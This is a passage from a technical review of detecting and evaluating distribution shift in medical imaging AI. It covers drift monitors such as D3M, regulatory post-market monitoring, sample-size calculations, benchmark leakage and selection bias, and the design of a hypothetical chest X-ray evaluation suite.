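An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what has changed, because a correction for prevalence can make predictions worse if the real cause is a new scanner. After detecting a shift, Roschewitz and colleagues identify its type without labels for the new images:

1. Estimate from the model's outputs how common each class is in the new batch.
2. Resample the labelled reference batch so that its classes have the same frequencies.
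3. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the shift is in prevalence only.
4. If the features still differ, compare the outputs. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, both prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise, only the images have changed.

In the 2025 version of Roschewitz and colleagues' paper, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts on average with 500 images. In the longer 2024 version, it identified 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images.

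Step 1 relies on the model's outputs, which a change of scanner can also affect. If a software upgrade raises all scores, the method may estimate that more patients are ill and report a mixed shift when only the images have changed. The method also cannot distinguish a change of scanner from a change of patients, so a hospital would still need to check its equipment and patient records.

### Chest X-rays during the arrival of COVID-19

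*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three Canadian hospitals before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A model predicted 14 findings, and a monitor compared the images' features and the model's outputs with earlier data. The model's AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, but the monitor detected the wave's start and end after a delay.

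The stable AUROC may mean that the shift did little harm, but an average over 14 findings can also hide a drop in one of them. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital in another experiment, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. The monitor's alarms also do not show what caused the shift. The pandemic may have changed which other patients came to hospital and how staff took their X-rays.

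The monitor's sensitivity depended strongly on the number of images. The researchers increased the share of men in the new data and repeated the test with batches of different sizes. The monitor never detected the change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Sensitivity also varied by age group. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in patients aged 65 and over. One possible reason is that older patients already made up 62% of the data and younger ones only 6%, but the pattern did not hold for other patient groups.

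The statistical tests did not correct for repeated testing. A hospital that tests once a day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 days.

### Alarms meant only for falling performance

Nguyen and colleagues try to avoid alarms about harmless shifts. Their method, D3M, is used to find inputs on which several plausible versions of a model disagree. The versions differ only in the last layer, whose outputs vary at random within the range the training data support. They should mostly agree on patients like those in the training data and disagree more on patients the data cover poorly.

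For a batch of $m$ patients, let $\bar{y}_i$ be the main model's prediction for patient $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ the prediction from random draw $k$. D3M calculates the largest disagreement over all draws,

$$\phi=\max_k\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)}\neq\bar{y}_i\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for each disagreement and 0 otherwise. Before deployment, it repeats this for many batches of ordinary data. Suppose $\phi$ is below 9% in 95% of them. If the random draws for a later batch disagree with the main model on at most 7% of patients, D3M raises no alarm, but if one draw disagrees on 14%, it does. The hospital needs neither labels for new patients nor access to the original training data, which may be confidential.

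Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. In the first test, the model trained on records from before 2018 and received later records in half-year batches. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. In the second, the model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and received batches with a growing share of patients of other ages. Its performance clearly fell, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the change. The age test alone therefore does not show an advantage for D3M, but it does show that D3M's fewer alarms in the first test were not simply due to an inability to raise them.

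D3M can also work with very few cases. On tissue images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, it detected the fall in performance in 89% of trials with 10 images, compared with 16% for a test on outputs. But its results can vary widely between runs. With 50 patients from other hospitals in a heart disease dataset, its average detection rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, compared with 98% for a test that trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new.

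No label-free method can detect every failure. If doctors redefine a disease but the patients stay the same, the model's inputs and outputs do not change, so D3M's disagreement score does not change either. Badea and colleagues found that the best warning signal depends on how harm is measured. In their chest X-ray experiments, the change in average predicted probability best predicted errors in those probabilities, while a measure based on image features best predicted a fall in AUROC.

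### What regulators require

Regulators in Europe and the United States expect monitoring to continue after a medical AI product goes on sale. Koch, Schürch and colleagues explain that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use, to show that they still perform within the validated limits. In the United States, monitoring is a key part of the Food and Drug Administration's "Total Product Life Cycle" approach, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies.

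The US regulator also accepts *predetermined change control plans* for future updates. According to *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, such a plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make them. With a plan in place, the manufacturer may not need a new application for each updated model. However, these plans cover changes to the AI program, and in Scotland the mammography machines changed while the program stayed the same. The radiology societies list software updates to imaging machines among the reasons to expect a fixed model's performance to decline, and advise each institution to set up its own oversight.

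*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) reports that current monitoring often relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. Checks may become even rarer if AI programs report some images without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that radiologists would then no longer find errors in the course of their work, and suggests that they reread a random sample of the X-rays the program classifies as normal.

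The size of that sample determines which problems it can detect. If 1% of the program's "normal" X-rays are abnormal, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Detecting a rise in this error rate from 1% to 2% with 80% probability would take about 2,300 X-rays from before the change and as many from after it.

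## Design choices in an evaluation suite and what each one costs

A hospital can label only a limited number of X-rays, so anyone who builds an evaluation suite has to decide which shifts to test and how precisely to measure each one.

### Narrow and wide groups

Narrow groups, such as single years of age, show where a model fails but leave few images in each group. If a model is right on a share $p$ of all images of some kind, its measured accuracy on $n$ random ones has a 95% interval of about

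$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model scores 90% on 200 images, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/200}\approx0.042$, or about 4 points. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

Telling two groups apart can take many more images. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs

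$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes $7.84\times(0.09+0.1056)/0.02^2\approx3{,}800$ images per group, while detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes only about 200. A suite with 200 images per age band can therefore detect large drops, like those in infants, but will usually miss a drop of two or three points.

The formula assumes that the two groups contain different images. Fewer images are needed when two models read the same X-rays, or one model reads two scans of the same slide, because most errors occur on the same cases. If the first model alone is right on 4% of images and the second alone on 2%, detecting the two-point difference in accuracy takes about 1,170 images.

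Several images from one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients. If 200 images come from 50 patients, four from each, and errors on images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 80 independent images. The margin of error then grows from 4.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues (2026), in *UltraBench 2*, a suite of 21 ultrasound tasks, allow for this by resampling whole patients wherever a dataset identifies them. Their standard error also includes the variation between training runs:

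$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}+\sigma_{\text{boot}}^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation across $S=5$ runs, and $\sigma_{\text{boot}}$ is the standard deviation across 2,000 resamples of the test set. The paper notes that the standard error doesn't account for a different split of the data or for patients from a different source. A small standard error therefore doesn't show that the result would hold at a new hospital.

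Narrow groups also produce false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten age bands with 200 images each, the lowest measured score will average about 87%. With wide groups, a single score for all children can hide many errors in infants. A designer can limit both problems by fixing a few bands before scoring any model and placing the boundaries where earlier tests found large differences, such as after age two for chest X-rays.

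### Re-split datasets and data from new sites

A designer can create a natural shift by dividing an existing dataset differently, for instance by putting all the oldest patients in the test set. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, on which models predict where vehicles will go next. One function describes each scene, for example by scoring how dangerous it is, and a second decides which scenes to hold out, such as the 15% with the highest scores. They argue that this requires no new data and keeps the format and quality of the scenes fixed, so the chosen shift is the only thing that varies.

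Their results show that difficulty can also vary. The table gives the change in error for a car's predicted final position from familiar to held-out scenes. The naive model uses only the car's own past movement, while the other two also use the road map and nearby traffic.

| Held-out scenes | Naive model | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1.2% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| Most irrelevant traffic, then removed | +12.3% | +27.4% | +21.3% |
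| Most dangerous | +3.0% | +21.2% | +11.5% |
| Unusual road layouts | −4.6% | +36.6% | +8.0% |

The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads. The naive model did better on these than on familiar scenes, so AutoBot's large rise in error there may understate the effect of the shift. For the test in the second row, Navarro and colleagues also deleted the irrelevant vehicles from the held-out scenes, which makes the test partly synthetic. The naive model never receives data on other vehicles, so the deletion cannot explain its 12.3% rise in error. The researchers trained each model only once per split, so part of each difference may be variation between training runs.

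Data from a new site are closer to what a hospital would meet after buying a program. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results for models trained on each of four public collections, with thresholds set on that same collection, and tested on the other three. But CheXpert comes from Stanford and covers 2002 to 2017, while PadChest comes from a Spanish hospital and covers 2009 to 2017. Differences in patients, machines, years and labelling could all contribute to a drop in performance between the two.

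The two designs work well together. Suppose a model loses 12 points at a new site, and re-splitting the original data by age and by machine accounts for three of them. The other nine then come from something else, perhaps the labels, or from an effect that appears only when age and machine change together.

### Shifts chosen because they lower scores

WILDS, like Wild-Time, favours shifts that lower scores. Koh and colleagues left out datasets without large drops, including the police stops and the reviews split by year, so the average drop in WILDS doesn't estimate how often natural shifts do harm. If scores fell by 14 points on ten of 20 candidate datasets and stayed the same on the other ten, a benchmark of the first ten would show an average drop of 14 points, twice the average across all 20.

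One of the omitted datasets contains photographs taken from cars, and the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as bicycles and traffic lights, appear in each. About half of the training photographs showed daytime scenes. Accuracy was 87.1% on photographs with a similar mix of daytime and other scenes and 89.7% on photographs taken outside daytime, so darkness caused no visible drop. Moving from New York to California lowered accuracy by only one point, from 87.9% to 86.9%.

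Darkness may still harm driving systems despite these results. The training data included many dark scenes, and tail lights can reveal a car whose outline is hard to see. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were worse at locating and outlining objects outside daytime. The choice of measure may also matter, because accuracy counts every object that a model correctly calls absent. If fewer pedestrians and bicycles appear at night, a model can score higher without recognizing objects any better. Whether a benchmark includes a shift can therefore depend as much on the task and the measure as on the shift itself.

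Reporting the largest of several measured drops also overstates the true drop. Suppose a designer tries five cutoff years, each with a true drop of five points and an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of two points. The largest measured drop will average about 7.3 points. The designer can avoid this bias by choosing the cutoff on one half of the test data and reporting the drop on the other half.

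To keep UltraBench 2 useful for longer, Radhachandran and colleagues looked for tasks on which models still had room to improve and limited training to 1,000 examples per task. Both decisions help separate good models from bad ones, but a hospital with more training data might get better results than the benchmark suggests.

To estimate how often shifts lower performance, benchmark designers have to list the candidate shifts before anyone scores a model, and publish every result. Much of the labelling will then go into tests that find no drop.

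### Fixed and refreshed test sets

A fixed test set allows a fair comparison between this year's model and one from five years ago, provided that neither has trained on the test images. This is hard to guarantee when the images are public. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched the web collection LAION for identical or nearly identical copies of test images and found copies of 4.6% of the ImageNet images and 10.7% of those in OpenImages, another collection of labelled photographs.

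A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet images with copies in LAION and 53.5% of the others. The difference may overstate the benefit of overlap, since widely copied photographs may also be easier to recognise. Because there were so few copies, removing them lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points. Overlap can also reduce accuracy. Some ImageNet test images have near-copies with a different label in ImageNet's own training set, and a ResNet-50 correctly classified only 31% of these test images.

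A search for copies also misses familiar styles. For example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that drawings in CLIP's training data helped it with other drawings.

Public medical datasets sometimes include one another's images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined collections of brain MRI scans and found that 29% of the test images in one collection, and 66% in another, had near-copies in the same collection's training set. The first collection also includes most of the second. If a developer trains on the first and reports "external validation" on the second, about four in five of the test images are ones the model was trained on. A chest X-ray collection used as a control had no such copies.

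Pathology has the same problem at the level of patients and hospitals. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) matched patient codes between training and test sets for models that answer questions about tissue slides. One training set contained 83% to 100% of the patients in each of four test sets. Another shared no patients with its test set, but every test patient came from a hospital represented in training, so the test doesn't measure performance at unseen hospitals.

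Zhang and colleagues also report that one model scored 3 to 8 points higher on patients in its training data than on unseen patients, but this evidence is weak. Their largest comparison had only 58 cases from unseen patients, so its 3.8-point difference has a margin of error of more than 13 points. One of their four comparisons is also contained in another, which makes the agreement among the four less convincing than it seems.

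Medical images can look alike without being copies. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. One image encoder flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark, and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. They inspected the 20 strictest matches, and almost all showed the same view of different patients.

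The test of the benchmarks' text gave clearer results. A model that was not trained on a dataset should assign no higher probability to its published order than to a shuffled one. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models assigned a higher probability to the published order, while an older non-medical model did not. No model showed this sign of exposure on another benchmark, VQA-RAD.

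Restricting access to a dataset offers some protection against models being trained on it. *CheXGenBench* (2025) argues that web scraping is very unlikely to have captured MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection that requires a signed agreement, but a developer with access could still train on it deliberately. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) notes that the listed pretraining sources for CheXficient, a chest X-ray model, include VinDr-CXR, the adult collection in the benchmark by Inácio and colleagues. When a developer publishes no such list, outsiders cannot rule out that the model was trained on an older public dataset.

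Collecting test images after a model's training has ended keeps them out of its pretraining data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Prov-GigaPath, a pathology model pretrained on data from before March 2023. Its developers tested it on 403 patients with bowel cancer from after that date. Such a test is not necessarily external, since the new patients may come from the same hospitals as the old ones.

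Repeated use also makes a test set's scores less reliable, because developers keep the changes that happen to raise them. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a medical model whose earlier versions had been scored on the main test, so its developers added two sets on which no model was tested until the final version was fixed. The smaller set has 76 cases, which gives a margin of error of nearly seven points at 90% accuracy.

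A hidden test set stays useful longer than a public one. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping part of each benchmark private and having developers submit models to an isolated server. However, outsiders cannot check the labels or study the errors when the data is hidden. UltraBench 2 has no hidden part, so its public leaderboard accepts only open-source models whose results others can reproduce.

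Refreshing a test set more often leaves fewer labelled images for each version. A team that can label 2,000 images a year can measure an accuracy of 90% to within 1.3 points once a year, or to within 2.6 points every quarter. New images may also be harder than old ones. Scoring an unchanged reference model on both sets helps to show whether a drop in accuracy comes from harder images or a worse model, but only if the reference model never trained on the old set.

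### Missing dates and ages

Splitting data by time or age requires dates or ages, which privacy protection often removes. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, note that data holders commonly delete timestamps before releasing medical data. Under the US "safe harbor" standard for health records, they must reduce a patient's dates to the year and combine all ages above 89 into one category. Some datasets instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the time between two scans of the same patient but not the order of scans from different patients.

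Without dates, researchers can only split the data at random. Zhou and colleagues compared random splits with EMDOT, a simulation in which they trained models on data up to a given date and tested them on later records. The random splits mostly gave higher scores than any model built at the time could have achieved, and they also changed which model researchers would choose. More complex models beat logistic regression at first, but fell behind it after about four years on colon cancer records and about seven months on COVID-19 records.

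Dates also help explain a drop in performance. In the lung cancer records, AUROC jumped around 1988, when new codes for the extent of disease came into use, and several models got much worse in 2003, when those codes disappeared. Likewise, the Scottish mammography service could trace its rise in recalls to a software upgrade only because the image files recorded the software version.

A hospital can release less revealing fields instead of exact ones, such as an age band, a calendar quarter and a machine's software version. It has to choose the bands well, because outside researchers cannot divide them later. Detailed combinations of these fields can still identify people. With 12 age bands, 20 quarters and five machines, a dataset of 6,000 images has an average of five images per combination, and some patients will be the only ones in their combination. Running the tests inside the hospital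 and releasing only the scores avoids this risk, but then others cannot examine the images.

### Several shifts at once

A new X-ray machine may arrive in the same year that a hospital begins to use a program on children. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program's accuracy is as follows:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 92% | 90% |
| Young children | 86% | 70% |

The new machine lowers the score by two points for adults and 16 for young children. A suite that changes one thing at a time would measure 90% for adults on the new machine, 86% for young children on the old one and perhaps 91% for adults a year later. These scores average 89%, and the hospital could not tell from them that the score for young children on the new machine is 70%.

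The average would be a poor summary even if the shifts did not interact. A model with scores of 98%, 97% and 75% has the same average as one that scores 90% on all three tests, but a children's hospital may care only about the 75%. When Navarro and colleagues scored models on both quality and stability under shift, the two rankings were nearly opposite, and the naive model was the most stable and the least accurate. Measures of the same model can also worsen by different amounts. On the most dangerous traffic scenes, the average error in final position rose by 11%, but the collision rate rose by 26%.

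*FedMedICL* (Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues, 2024) varied several shifts together. It divided six medical image datasets among simulated hospitals, which trained a shared model without exchanging images. Each hospital had its own mix of diseases and patients, and the patient mix, usually by age, changed over four periods. Simple class balancing, which shows a model rare and common diagnoses equally often, had the best average on five of the six datasets. Two more advanced methods that had done well in benchmarks of single shifts fell short on all six.

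One of the five wins means little because every method scored about 50% on that dataset, no better than always giving the most common answer. The short training rounds may also have hurt the advanced methods, as Alhamoud and colleagues suggest for one of them. They simulate their time periods from existing images and mention the device manufacturer only as a possible extension. The benchmark therefore combines age with a changing patient mix, but not with real calendar time or a new scanner.

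In their simulation of COVID-19, class balancing learned to recognise the new disease quickly but got worse at recognising the old ones. A method that kept rehearsing old examples remained good at the old diseases but was slow to learn COVID-19. An average over all diseases could rate the two methods equally, although a hospital in the first weeks of a pandemic would have good reason to prefer class balancing.

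The effect of combined shifts is not simply the sum of their separate effects. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. They made some attributes rare in training, left others out, and correlated others with the label, for example by making nearly all the squares in a set of coloured shapes red. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. But when colour predicted shape in training, adding another shift made almost no further difference, so summing the separate losses would have overestimated the combined loss, whereas in the invented table it underestimates it.

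Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others, which seems to conflict with the results of Alhamoud and colleagues. The results may differ because only Alhamoud and colleagues divided training among hospitals and changed the data during training.

Testing every combination of age, period and machine is rarely practical. Four age bands, three periods and three machines make 36 groups, which require 7,200 images at 200 per group and about 137,000 at 3,800 per group. A designer therefore has to choose the few combinations that will occur in deployment.

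### A small suite for one chest X-ray system

A hypothetical hospital uses a program to flag pneumonia on adults' X-rays. Next year it wants to use the program for children aged two and over, and it will install a second X-ray machine beside the old one.

The first step is to write down what the test should establish. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, call such a document an *evaluation contract*. Their example is self-driving cars, where counts of reported crashes cannot rank companies whose cars drive different distances on different roads. For the hospital, the contract could read as follows:

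| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | At today's threshold, the program finds at least 80% of pneumonia cases in each group |
| Patients | Everyone aged two or over with a chest X-ray at this hospital, one image per patient |
| Correct answer | Majority of three radiologists who do not see the program's output |
| Program | One fixed version, run silently so that it does not affect care |
| Overlap | Only images taken after the program's training ended |
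| Records kept | Age in months, date, machine, software version and ward |

Six groups of X-rays are enough to test each planned change and the most worrying combination:

| Patients | Machine | Period | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Old | This year | Starting point |
| Adults | Old | Next year | Effect of time |
| Adults | New | Next year | Effect of the machine |
| Ages 7–17 | Old | Next year | Effect of age |
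| Ages 2–6 | Old | Next year | Effect of younger age |
| Ages 2–6 | New | Next year | Effect of younger age and machine together |

Each of the middle four groups differs in one recorded respect from a group of adults imaged on the old machine. Unrecorded differences could remain, for example if staff sent the sickest patients to the nearer machine. Assigning patients to machines at random would prevent this without exposing anyone to a second X-ray. The radiologists should read images from all the groups in mixed order, so that a gradual change in their standards is not mistaken for an effect of time.

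The suite makes five comparisons, one for each of the four single changes and one for the combination. At a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 23%, so the hospital uses 1%. This raises the critical value in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 2.58, and detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% then takes about 290 pneumonia cases per group. With 300 cases and 300 X-rays without pneumonia in each group, the suite needs 3,600 labelled images. The combination is harder to test because it involves four groups. For the suite to have the same chance of detecting a difference, the new machine would have to lower sensitivity by about 12 percentage points more in young children than in adults.

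To separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the X-rays at ages 2 to 6, the developer could replace some of the adult training images with children's images from PediCXR and retrain the program. The hospital could then score both versions on the same X-rays. If retraining is not possible, radiologists who did not help set the correct answers could read a sample from each group.

The hospital reports sensitivity and specificity for each group, with no overall average. It also sets its decision rule in advance, for example using the program in a group only if the whole 95% interval for sensitivity lies above 80%. In a group with 300 pneumonia cases, the program would have to detect at least 253. Pneumonia is far more common in the groups than on the wards, so the hospital has to reweight the results before estimating how many alarms will be false.

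Cases from the youngest children on the new machine will take the longest to collect. If the machine takes 50 X-rays a week of children aged 2 to 6 and one in ten shows pneumonia, collecting 300 pneumonia cases will take 60 weeks. Merging all the children into one age band would be quicker but could hide a model's failure on the youngest. Adding cases from another hospital would keep the band narrow, but that hospital's patients and equipment would become confounders.
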